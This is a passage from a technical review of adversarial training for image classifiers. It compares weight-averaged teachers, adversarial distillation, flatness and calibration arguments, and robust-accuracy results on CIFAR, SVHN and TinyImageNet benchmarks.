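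When the students are nearly identical, the approximation is excellent, but the ensemble adds little because every member makes nearly the same prediction. This may be why the teacher's lead over the student shrinks late in training. The expansion proves the approximation for smooth networks with nearby weights, but the claim that an average of predictions makes a better training target is empirical.

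### Does flatness cause robust generalisation?

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. A common conjecture is that flat minima generalise better because test data shift the loss slightly, and a slight shift does little harm in a flat region. Wu and colleagues suggest that weight averaging improves robustness partly through its smoothing effect. However, averaging can bring a network closer to the centre of a minimum without moving it to a flatter region. In a perfectly quadratic bowl, for example, the average of several points around the bottom has a lower loss than the points do on average, but the curvature is the same everywhere.

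Zhang and colleagues measured flatness in adversarially trained ResNet-18s. They added random noise, scaled to the size of each filter, to the weights and generated new PGD-10 attacks against each altered network. At the best checkpoints, the adversarial loss rose gently as the noise grew. At the last checkpoints, it rose more steeply, but less steeply for networks trained with a consistency loss than for those trained with PGD-AT.

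Zhang and colleagues also tracked the average gradient norm of each loss term. The cross-entropy gradient was larger early in training, and the consistency gradient dominated after about epoch 100. In plain PGD-AT, the cross-entropy gradient kept growing and stayed high, which they take as the cause of the late overfitting. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not show causation, because the learning rate also dropped at epoch 100. A small consistency gradient is also expected early on, because a network that has learned little gives similar outputs for clean and attacked images.

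In all these measurements the network was its own teacher. They therefore give evidence about the consistency loss and none about the averaged teacher.

Zhang and colleagues describe most earlier remedies for robust overfitting as forms of consistency regularisation that differ in the teacher, the distance measure and the pair of images compared. This classification is useful, but it does not show that consistency is what makes the remedies work, because many of them also soften labels or average weights.

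Other work supports a correlation between flatness and robust generalisation. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, proposed average-case and worst-case measures of how much the robust loss changes when the weights do. Dong, Xu and colleagues compared four measures of network complexity on models trained with true and random labels. Three of them, two weight norms and the curvature of the loss around the input, failed to track the robust generalisation gap, and networks trained on random labels sometimes scored as less complex than those trained on true labels. The fourth, flatness with respect to the weights, was more reliable, but they concluded that robust generalisation remained unexplained.

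Recent theory gives several reasons to doubt that flatness is the cause. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) considers networks that fit every training label while their scores grow without limit. The loss becomes arbitrarily flat, even when some labels are wrong and the network has badly overfitted. So if attacked images do carry unsuitable labels, as the label-noise account holds, a network could memorise them all and still sit in a flat region. In the paper's experiments, however, gradient descent with a constant step size did not reach such solutions, especially with many training examples.

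*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima can generalise poorly even in convex problems, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points to evidence that sharp minima can generalise well. Flatness therefore does not guarantee good generalisation, but both results concern accuracy without an attack, so they do not settle whether flatness helps in adversarial training.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that flatness implies robustness close to an input but not further away. In their experiments, adversarial examples often lay in large, flat regions where the network was confidently wrong. This can happen because confidence alone can make a network look flat. One common measure of flatness in the last layer contains the factor 1 − ‖p‖², where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. For (0.7,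 0.2, 0.1) the factor is 0.46, and for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) it is 0.04, whichever class is correct.

Opazo (2026) reports in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that even the local guarantee has a gap. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of individual examples cancel out but need not be zero, and the published robustness guarantee omits them. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples at the same point, two of one class and one of the other. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on one of them by more than 210 times what the guarantee allows. In five trained CIFAR-10 ResNets, shifting an image's internal features in the direction that most increases the loss always raised the loss by more than the curvature term alone predicted, even when the shift was only 0.3% of the features' length.

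Opazo also shows why it is hard to test whether flatness affects generalisation by penalising a flatness measure during training. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class leaves all predictions unchanged but can make the measure arbitrarily large. The penalty then has different effects on two classifiers that make identical predictions, so an experimenter cannot attribute a change in generalisation to a property of the classifier itself.

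The filter-scaled noise in Zhang and colleagues' plots has a similar weakness, because a larger shared vector would increase the noise. Weight decay shrinks this vector during training, though, so the vector probably did not produce their result. Flatness accompanies better robust generalisation in several adversarial training experiments, but neither theory nor a clean intervention has shown that it is the cause. A convincing test would vary flatness while holding prediction confidence fixed.

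### Calibration and stable outputs

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it should be right on about 70% of the images to which it gives 70% confidence. Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with an adversarially trained one to find out what outputs a robust network should produce. They measured the entropy of each prediction, which is zero when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally.

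The ordinary network was confident on almost all inputs. Trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, whose classes were mostly new to it, it still gave low-entropy predictions, while the robust network was much less certain. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's mistakes ranged from very confident to very uncertain, while the robust network was mostly uncertain when it was wrong. The robust network's predictions also had high average entropy on both clean and attacked images.

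These histograms show cautious predictions, but caution is only part of calibration. A network that is right 82% of the time but reports 60% confidence is cautious and badly calibrated. Establishing calibration would require comparing confidence with accuracy directly.

Wu and colleagues also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far PGD-10 moved each prediction. This is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint, and it ranges from 0 to 0.69. The robust network's predictions moved little even when the attack succeeded, while the ordinary network's changed drastically. A small movement can still change the predicted class. If the clean prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the attacked one is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the prediction switches from the first class to the second, but the divergence is only 0.05. A cautious network can be switched by a small movement because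 its top class is only slightly ahead of the others.

Wu and colleagues infer from these measurements that training targets should not be too confident, should reflect how each image resembles other classes, and should be the same for an image and its attacked versions. An averaged teacher's clean prediction has all these properties if the student is already fairly robust. It also avoids the high confidence of an ordinarily trained teacher, which a robust student might not be able to match on clean images.

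It is still a conjecture that imitating the cautious, stable outputs of adversarially trained networks makes a network more robust, because those outputs may be only a by-product of adversarial training. Wu and colleagues warn that excessive label smoothing makes gradient masking more likely, so soft targets can also make a network appear more robust than it is. Label smoothing is a fairer control for the teacher's targets if it gives the true class the teacher's average confidence and divides the rest equally among the other classes. If the teacher's targets do no better than this control, the gain comes from caution rather than from the teacher's knowledge of the image.

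## Measured gains on image classifiers

Adding an averaged teacher to adversarial training has usually raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by one to four percentage points. The gain is smaller when the baseline without a teacher also uses averaged weights, and little of it remains on large networks. Clean accuracy has risen in some experiments and fallen in others.

### Results for PGD-AT+MT

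Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without the averaged teacher, for 200 epochs on each CIFAR data set and 80 on SVHN. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the larger WRN-28-10 and also added the teacher to TRADES. For each run they report the highest robust accuracy that any checkpoint reached, so the gains in the table are in addition to any from early stopping. They mention no separate validation images, so all the scores may be slightly too high.

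| Data set and network | Base method | AutoAttack, base | AutoAttack, with teacher | Clean, base | Clean, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 46.96% | 50.75% | 83.62% | 83.56% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 49.57% | 51.16% | 82.69% | 82.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 24.13% | 26.03% | 56.96% | 58.17% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 24.20% | 25.72% | 57.14% | 58.20% |
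| SVHN, ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 46.41% | 50.71% | 88.96% | 91.67% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 43.20% | 50.68% | 90.56% | 90.48% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | PGD-AT | 51.56% | 53.46% | 86.84% | 84.52% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 52.14% | 55.03% | 83.96% | 85.28% |

Robust accuracy rose in all eight comparisons. On CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, the ResNet-18's accuracy rose by 3.79 percentage points under attack and fell by only 0.06 points without one. The WRN-28-10 gained 1.90 points under attack but lost 2.32 points without one. With TRADES, the WRN-28-10 improved on both measures.

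The largest gain, 7.48 points for TRADES on SVHN, is the least trustworthy. The TRADES network kept about 61% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, and adding the teacher hardly changed that figure. The gain appears only under AutoAttack, where the baseline scored 17 points lower than under PGD. It is probably due more to a fault in that baseline than to the teacher.

### Results for ADR

Wu and colleagues used nearly the same training settings but chose the checkpoint more carefully, selecting it by robust accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images and only then running AutoAttack on the test images. They also report results for the final checkpoint, which show what a developer would get without early stopping. The next table gives their AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18. The ADR figures are for the student, so they include no gain from testing with averaged weights.

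| Data set | Base method | Best, base | Best, with ADR | Final, base | Final, with ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 48.81% | 50.38% | 43.19% | 47.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 50.10% | 51.02% | 48.17% | 50.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 24.95% | 26.87% | 19.66% | 24.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.71% | 26.42% | 23.78% | 25.15% |
| TinyImageNet-200 | PGD-AT | 18.06% | 19.46% | 15.86% | 18.83% |
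| TinyImageNet-200 | TRADES | 17.35% | 19.17% | 16.40% | 18.86% |

ADR adds between 0.92 and 1.92 points of robust accuracy at the best checkpoint and between 1.37 and 4.57 at the final one. The gain is larger at the final checkpoint because ADR slows robust overfitting, though it doesn't stop it. With PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy falls by 3.20 points between the best and final checkpoints with ADR, compared with 5.62 without it.

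Early stopping therefore still matters. On both CIFAR data sets, plain PGD-AT with early stopping beats the final checkpoint of PGD-AT with ADR. In the other four rows, the final checkpoint with ADR is better than the best checkpoint without it.

On CIFAR-10, ADR left the clean accuracy of the best PGD-AT checkpoint almost unchanged, at 82.41% compared with 82.52% without it. On TinyImageNet-200, it raised clean accuracy by 2.32 points with PGD-AT and by 3.33 with TRADES. Wu and colleagues attribute such gains to the best checkpoint coming later in training. A network that overfits less reaches its peak robust accuracy later, when its clean accuracy has usually had more time to rise.

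ADR's gain on CIFAR-10 is larger than the random variation between runs. Wu and colleagues trained five networks with each method and tested them under 100-step PGD. ADR led by 2.31 points on average, and the standard deviation was below 0.2 points for both methods.

### How much averaging achieves by itself

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* measured the effect of weight averaging without a teacher. Over ten runs of PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 had a mean robust accuracy of 50.80%, with a spread of 0.23 points. Averaging its weights with η = 0.999 raised this to 52.21%, a gain of 1.41 points, while clean accuracy fell from 84.85% to 84.62%. The gain was similar for any η between 0.995 and 0.999 but disappeared at 0.975 and below. The paper measured robust accuracy with two of AutoAttack's four attacks plus MultiTargeted, which targets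 particular wrong classes. For every CIFAR-10 network tested both ways, this combination agreed with the full AutoAttack to within 0.1 points.

Zhang and colleagues do not report the equivalent run, with averaged weights and λ = 0. Their WRN-28-10 gained 1.90 points with PGD-AT, so if averaging contributed 1.41 points there too, the teacher's targets added only about half a point. Their ResNet-18 gained 3.79 points, much more than averaging usually adds, so some of that gain must come from the targets. Their comparison of several remedies on that network supports this. The train–test gap is again measured under PGD-10 at the end of training.

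| Method, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Clean | Train–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 46.96% | 83.62% | 42.05 |
| Distillation from trained networks, with weight averaging | 49.22% | 83.63% | 20.77 |
| Agreement between two attacked versions | 49.16% | 84.73% | 17.64 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.30% | 82.56% | 18.76 |
| Averaged teacher | 50.75% | 83.56% | 17.41 |

Temporal ensembling, which averages no weights, gains 3.34 points from its targets alone. The averaged teacher gains only 0.45 points more, and testing with averaged weights could account for that difference. The method in the third row augments an image in two ways, attacks both versions and trains the network to give them similar predictions. It has no averaged teacher or clean target, yet its train–test gap is almost as small as the averaged teacher's.

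These results agree with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that consistency, rather than averaging, narrows the gap. The agreement method has a narrower gap than temporal ensembling but is 1.14 points less robust, which again suggests that the gap is a poor target for tuning.

With TRADES as the base method, the targets look less useful. Temporal ensembling lowered robust accuracy from 49.57% to 48.97%, while the averaged teacher raised it to 51.16%. Weight averaging may explain most of that rise, since in Wu and colleagues' experiments it added exactly one point to a TRADES ResNet-18 without any targets from a teacher.

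### Adding the targets to an averaged network

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct test because they measured averaging and ADR's targets separately and together. The table gives their AutoAttack results with PGD-AT at the best checkpoint. The last column shows the change from adding ADR's targets to averaging.

| Data set | Network | PGD-AT | Averaging | Targets | Both | Added by targets |
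|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 48.81% | 49.93% | 50.38% | 50.85% | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 24.95% | 26.27% | 26.87% | 27.51% | 1.24 |
| TinyImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 18.06% | 19.30% | 19.46% | 20.23% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 52.12% | 53.97% | 53.25% | 54.10% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 28.45% | 30.22% | 29.35% | 30.46% | 0.24 |
| TinyImageNet-200 | WRN-34-10 | 20.76% | 22.77% | 21.85% | 23.01% | 0.24 |

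The targets help more than averaging on the ResNet-18, and they still add about one point to an averaged network. Averaging helps more on the WRN-34-10, where the targets add at most a quarter of a point. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. All three gains on the larger network are positive, but none is clearly larger than that noise.

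The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains in every row. For the WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, averaging adds 1.85 points and the targets add 1.13, but together they add only 1.98. The two methods seem to correct much of the same problem. These results go against the idea that reducing overfitting with a teacher would make averaging more valuable.

Once the weights are averaged, the targets also tend to lower clean accuracy, which fell by 0.55 to 2.62 points in five of the six rows. It rose only for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, from 53.54% to 58.30%, but the averaged network there had unusually low clean accuracy, 2.27 points below plain PGD-AT.

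Two things might explain why the targets help the larger network less. It used the temperature and mixing ratio from the ResNet-18, so better settings could raise the gain. A larger network may also need soft targets less. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, argue that robust overfitting comes from training images that a network cannot learn robustly, because confident targets on these images push it to memorise noise. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 networks using six training methods and counted the images that all 60 misclassified. They found 5,217 for the ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the WRN-34-10. If soft targets help mainly on such images, the larger network has less to gain. This is a conjecture for averaged teachers, since Lee and Chung studied separately trained ones.

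Wu and colleagues also tried adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which shifts the weights to raise the loss before computing each update. For an averaged WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, AWP added 1.04 points and lengthened an epoch by 13%, while ADR's targets added 0.13 points and lengthened it by 6%. For a ResNet-18, the targets added more than AWP (0.92 points against 0.79) and also added less time. A developer with a large network would therefore do better to try AWP first.

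With PGD-AT, adding ADR to a network that already had averaging and AWP raised robust accuracy in all six settings, by between 0.11 and 1.14 points. With TRADES, the result depended on the data set:

| Data set, ResNet-18 with TRADES | Averaging | Averaging and ADR | Averaging and AWP | Averaging, AWP and ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.10% | 51.28% | 51.25% | 50.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.61% | 27.11% | 26.54% | 27.63% |
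| TinyImageNet-200 | 17.69% | 19.17% | 17.66% | 19.48% |

On CIFAR-10, adding ADR to the TRADES-trained network with averaging and AWP lowered its robust accuracy by 0.66 points and its clean accuracy from 81.48% to 80.84%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the teacher has less to add because TRADES already trains on a soft target, the network's own clean prediction. That doesn't explain the gains of more than a point on the other two data sets. Soft targets may matter more with many classes, because they can convey more similarities between classes. The PGD-AT results show no such trend, with gains over averaging of 0.92, 1.24 and 0.93 points for 10, 100 and 200 classes.

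### Comparisons between papers

On CIFAR-10, the PGD-AT baseline of Zhang and colleagues scores 46.96%, and that of Wu and colleagues scores 48.81%. Both groups trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with the same batch size, learning rate, weight decay and attack. The clearest difference in their stated settings is that Wu and colleagues used Nesterov momentum. The 1.85-point gap is about eight times the spread between runs of the WRN-28-10, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is larger than ADR's whole gain at the best checkpoint.

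The methods' final scores are almost level, even though the mean teacher's reported gain is 3.79 points and ADR's is 2.04. Among networks without averaged weights, temporal ensembling reaches 50.30% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and ADR's student reaches 50.38% in Wu and colleagues'. Among those with averaged weights, the mean teacher reaches 50.75% and ADR 50.85%. Measured against Wu and colleagues' baselines, the mean teacher's gain would be 1.94 points over plain PGD-AT and 0.82 over PGD-AT with averaged weights, which suggests that much of its reported gain depends on the baseline. This correction is rough, because whatever weakened the mean teacher's original baseline may also have weakened the mean teacher itself.

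The label "AT+ADR" in Wu and colleagues' comparison of defences on CIFAR-100 can mislead, because that network also uses weight averaging and AWP. It is listed at 28.50%, which is 2.47 points above the mean teacher's 26.03%. ADR's student alone reaches 26.87%. The mean teacher also uses averaged weights, so its closest match is ADR with averaging, which reaches 27.51% and leads by 1.48 points. Subtracting the 0.82-point difference between the PGD-AT baselines leaves only about 0.66 points to credit to ADR.

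The TinyImageNet-200 comparison lists 21.83% for the WRN-28-10 of Rebuffi and colleagues and 23.33% for a WRN-34-10 with ADR, averaging and AWP. But 21.83% is Rebuffi and colleagues' baseline, and their own method, CutMix with weight averaging, reached 23.83%. They tested it with the shorter set of attacks with MultiTargeted, which gave scores up to 0.8 points higher than AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, so the two methods may be about equal.

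A table sorted by robust accuracy can also hide a large loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues' ResNet-18 has 28.50% robust and 57.36% clean accuracy. They cite a network of the same size from Addepalli and colleagues, trained with stronger data augmentation, that has 27.62% robust and 66.69% clean accuracy. For most purposes, gaining 0.88 points of robust accuracy would not justify losing more than nine points of clean accuracy.

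### Augmentation, larger networks and synthetic images

Better data augmentation can produce larger gains than a teacher has so far. Rebuffi and colleagues trained with TRADES and averaged weights, once with ordinary crops and once with CutMix. Their runs lasted 400 epochs and used a smoother activation function than the usual ReLU, so comparisons with other papers are approximate.

| Network, CIFAR-10 | Robust, crops | Robust, CutMix | Clean, crops | Clean, CutMix |
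|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.52% | 52.28% | 83.12% | 80.57% |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | 84.32% | 86.09% |
| WRN-34-10 | 55.13% | 58.09% | 84.89% | 86.18% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 86.02% | 87.25% |

With CutMix, the WRN-34-10 is 2.83 points more robust than ADR's best network of the same architecture, at nearly the same clean accuracy. CutMix depends heavily on averaging, which added about five points to the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10, compared with 0.78 for ordinary crops. Without averaging, the WRN-28-10 trained with CutMix had a robust accuracy of about 52.5%. Zhang et al. and Wu et al. used only crops and flips in their main experiments, so it is unclear whether a teacher's targets would add anything to CutMix with averaging, which already prevents the robust overfitting that the targets are supposed to reduce.

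Larger networks also help, though less than extra images do. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, replacing the WRN-28-10 with a deeper and wider WRN-46-20 raised the robust accuracy of plain PGD-AT from 50.80% to 53.24%. Training the smaller network with 500,000 additional real images, labelled by another classifier, raised robust accuracy to 58.41% and clean accuracy from 84.85% to 90.93%.

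Synthetic images can replace the extra real ones. *Initial Query* includes an older copy of the CIFAR-10 table from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table lists a network similar to a ResNet-18, trained with 100 million synthetic images, at 58.63%, which is more than six points above the ResNet-18 with CutMix and three points above the best WRN-34-10 with ADR. *Adversarial Robustness*, CodeSOTA's collection of leaderboard results, gives 66.1% for a WRN-70-16 from Gowal and colleagues' 2021 work with generated data, about six points above the CutMix network of that size.

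The same list has two later WRN-70-16 networks from 2023, one by Wang and colleagues at 70.7% and one by Peng and colleagues at 71.1%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. The highest CIFAR-10 result in the two averaged-teacher papers is 55.26%, from a WRN-34-10 with ADR, averaging and AWP. The gap of more than 18 points is weak evidence about the teacher itself, because the leading networks had far more training data and computation. Still, it means a developer who wants the most robust classifier should look first to data and network size.

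A teacher might still improve such a network. Wu and colleagues added a million synthetic images to CIFAR-100 and used ADR. Robust accuracy rose from 28.50% to 29.59% on a network of ResNet-18 size and from 31.60% to 32.19% on a WRN-34-10. Clean accuracy on the WRN-34-10 fell from 62.21% to 59.60%. These runs also changed the activation function, batch size and learning-rate schedule. More importantly, Wu and colleagues did not report the same runs without ADR, so the results do not show how much the targets add when synthetic data are plentiful. Rebuffi and colleagues found that 500,000 extra real images eliminated robust overfitting and that averaging still helped. The targets may help less in that setting, since much of their benefit comes from reducing overfitting.

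Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested the full ImageNet data set or a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Their largest images were 64 pixels square. A remedy for robust overfitting could help on ImageNet, where Rice and colleagues found it to be severe. But early stopping already recovers the lost robustness, and the small gains on the WRN-34-10 give little reason to expect a large improvement beyond early stopping and averaging.

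## Averaged teacher or separately trained teacher

An averaged teacher is an average of the student's own past weights, so it is rarely much more robust than the student. In adversarial distillation, the student's targets are instead the predictions of a stronger network that was trained separately and then frozen. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reaches about 53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a well-chosen teacher, compared with about 51% for the averaged-teacher methods. A poorly chosen teacher gives no improvement over plain PGD-AT, even if it is among the most robust networks available.

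### What the fixed teacher sees

Adversarial distillation methods differ in which image the teacher classifies and where the training step uses its prediction. Lee and Chung (2026) compare the main methods in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*.

| Method | What the attack increases | What the student matches on the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | Cross-entropy with the hard label | The teacher's prediction on the clean image |
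| RSLAD | Distance from the teacher's prediction on the clean image | The teacher's prediction on the clean image |
| IAD | Cross-entropy with the hard label | The teacher's prediction, as far as it seems reliable |
| AdaAD | Distance from the teacher's prediction on the attacked image | The teacher's prediction on the attacked image |

Goldblum and colleagues introduced ARD in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2020). It keeps the attack of PGD-AT and replaces only the student's target. Zi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, put the teacher's prediction into the attack as well, so their method, RSLAD, needs no hard labels:

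$$\min_{\theta_s} \; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big( f_T(x) \,\|\, f(x';\theta_s) \big),$$

where f_T is the frozen teacher. Replacing f_T with a weight average of the student turns RSLAD into ADR with a mixing ratio and temperature of 1 and no correction for wrong predictions. PGD-AT+MT has the same arrangement but keeps the hard label in a separate term.

*Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu et al., 2021) introduces IAD, a method that estimates how reliable the teacher is on adversarial inputs and weights the distillation loss accordingly. As training progresses, IAD relies less on the teacher and more on what the student itself has learned, which brings the method closer to using an averaged teacher.

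### When a more robust teacher makes a worse student

Lee and Chung distilled 15 networks from RobustBench into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using six methods for each. They call a teacher effective if its students' mean robust accuracy is more than three points above the 46.46% of TRADES, and ineffective if it is more than three points below. Three teachers were effective, three were ineffective and nine fell in between. The table shows RSLAD results for two teachers of each kind. The late decline is the drop in the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD from its best checkpoint to its last.

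| Teacher | Network | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Late decline | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 | 98.1% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 | 67.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 | 19.9% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 | 14.9% |

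The most robust of these teachers produced a student eight points worse than the least robust one did. Zi and colleagues had attributed such failures to capacity, arguing that a small student cannot follow a much larger teacher. But the WRN-28-10 is far smaller than the WRN-70-16, and its student was almost ten points worse than the larger teacher's. Two other teachers were about the size of the student, and their students averaged only 46.7% and 45.4%.

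Using the bad teachers was little worse than using no teacher. With ARD, the student of the WRN-28-10 scored 40.79%, while plain PGD-AT scored 40.85%. One would expect this if the teacher is almost certain of the correct class, because its soft label is then almost identical to a hard label.

Much of the difference between teachers also comes from robust overfitting, which early stopping can limit. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one across five distillation methods. At the end of training, the students' mean accuracy under 20-step PGD was 42.46% with the confident teacher and 54.97% with the uncertain one. Accuracy had fallen by 7.23 and 0.53 points since the best checkpoints, so the means there were 49.69% and 55.50%. Early stopping would cut the gap from 12.5 points to 5.8, still larger than most gains from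 an averaged teacher.

### Attacks that transfer to the teacher

The last column of the table refers to transferable adversarial examples. Let δ_S be the perturbation made against the student and δ_T the one made against the teacher. An image counts as transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f_T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f_T(x+\delta_T)\big).$$

This means that under the student's attack, the teacher's prediction is at least as close to its prediction under its own worst-case attack as to its clean prediction. For this to hold, the teacher only has to become less certain, as it would under an attack on itself, and can still classify the input correctly.

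For images that do not transfer, ineffective teachers gave very confident predictions. Lee and Chung link this confidence to adversarial variance, which measures how much predictions under attack differ between students trained on different halves of the data. To test the link, they mixed the true label into the predictions of the Rebuffi network. The variance rose steadily with the label's share, and higher variance was associated with more overfitting. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between teachers, because only the targets changed.

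The evidence that non-transferable images themselves cause the harm is weaker. Lee and Chung trained for 90 epochs on the full training set, with the Bartoldson network as the teacher, then continued on only part of it. The 4,839 transferable images gave 44.00% robust accuracy, the other 45,161 gave 43.05%, and the full set gave 44.42%. The transferable images clearly helped more per image, but removing the others did not improve robust accuracy, which Lee and Chung attribute to the loss of training data.

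Their method, SAAD, therefore keeps every image and multiplies its distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the attacked version:

$$w_i = H\big(f_T(x_i+\delta_{S,i})\big).$$

If a ten-class teacher gives one class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the weight is 0.08. If it instead gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weight is 0.90.

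Lee and Chung use entropy as a proxy for transferability because attacking a large teacher at every step would take a lot of computation. They motivate this with a bound showing that the left side of the transferability condition exceeds the right by at least H + ln m, where H is the entropy and m is the smallest class probability in the teacher's prediction under its own worst-case attack. They concede that the bound is not very informative for overconfident teachers. In fact, it can never show that an image transfers with any margin, because with C classes H is at most ln C and ln m is at most −ln C, so their sum is never positive. The support for entropy is therefore empirical: it separated transferable images from others with an area under the ROC curve of 0.772, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

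With the ineffective WRN-28-10 as the teacher, SAAD raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.35%, from 44.76% with IGDM, the best earlier method. But SAAD also averages the student's weights, and when Lee and Chung gave IGDM the same averaging, it reached 48.18%, so averaging accounts for 3.4 of the 5.6 points. The averaged IGDM student also had higher clean accuracy than the SAAD student (86.09% against 83.69%). SAAD-C, a variant that also trains on the teacher's clean predictions for the images that SAAD gives low weight, raised clean accuracy to 86.39% but lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points.

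Choosing a better teacher helped more than compensating for a poor one. Plain RSLAD with the LTD network in the table reached 52.21%, nearly two percentage points more than SAAD with the WRN-28-10. With an effective teacher, SAAD and IGDM performed about equally, at 52.69% and 52.55%.

### Why confidence can hurt

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* offers a theory of the failure, based on training images that the student cannot learn robustly. The theory assumes two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of several patches, one containing a signal and the others only random noise. In most inputs, the signal lies along a direction u that the student, a two-layer network, can learn. In a few, it lies along another direction, v, in which the student has no weights, so the signal does not affect the student's output.

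Lee and Chung compare two teachers that are both confident and correct on the learnable inputs. The "good" teacher does not detect v and gives each class a probability of one half on the unlearnable inputs. The "bad" teacher detects v and is confident on those inputs too, so it is the better classifier.

Let q be the teacher's probability for the true class and z the student's score in favour of that class. The distillation loss then has the gradient

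$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \sigma(z) - q,$$

where σ(z) is the student's probability for the true class. On an unlearnable input, the student starts near σ(z) = 0.5. The good teacher's target is also 0.5, so the gradient is zero. The bad teacher's target is close to 1, which gives a gradient of about −0.5, the same as a hard label. Since the student cannot use v, it can reduce the loss only by memorising the noise in that particular input.

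According to the main theorem, with high probability, both students learn the useful direction u. With the good teacher, the student's response to noise stays at its initial level and its robust test error tends to zero. With the bad teacher, the student memorises the noise of at least one unlearnable input. An attacker can exploit this on new inputs, so the robust test error is at least about one half, even on inputs whose signal the student has learned. Ordinary adversarial training fails in the same way when there are unlearnable inputs and succeeds otherwise.

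The proof needs strong assumptions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, each patch must have at least as many dimensions as the square of the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting this condition, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. The attack during training can change only the signal patch, and the guarantee for the good teacher covers a limited training time, though this is long enough for the bad teacher's student to fail. The theorem shows that the mechanism is possible, but experiments are needed to determine whether it matters in practice.

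Two experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that it does. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones, which all of their ResNet-18s had misclassified under attack. PGD-AT and distillation from the confident WRN-28-10 did worse as the share grew, while distillation from the LTD network held steady. They also shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images. The robust test accuracy of PGD-AT followed the same course as with the correct labels, whereas shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images lowered it severely. The network had evidently learned very little that was useful from the correct labels of the unlearnable images.

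This leads to a test for choosing a teacher. The developer trains the student's architecture once with PGD-AT, takes its best checkpoint, and collects the training images that it misclassifies under PGD-10. A good teacher's predictions should have high average entropy on the attacked versions of these images. Across public CIFAR-10 networks, this kind of score correlated with the students' robust accuracy at above 0.9, while the teachers' own robust accuracy did not predict it. However, a network that gave every class the same probability would score highest, so the test is suitable only for ranking teachers that are already robust.

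### What carries over to an averaged teacher

The self-distillation experiment is the most relevant of these to an averaged teacher. Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT for 200 epochs and saved the checkpoint with the best robust test accuracy, usually from epochs 100 to 120, and the last checkpoint. They then used ARD to train new ResNet-18s, each with one of these checkpoints as its fixed teacher. The best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting in the student, and the last one made it worse.

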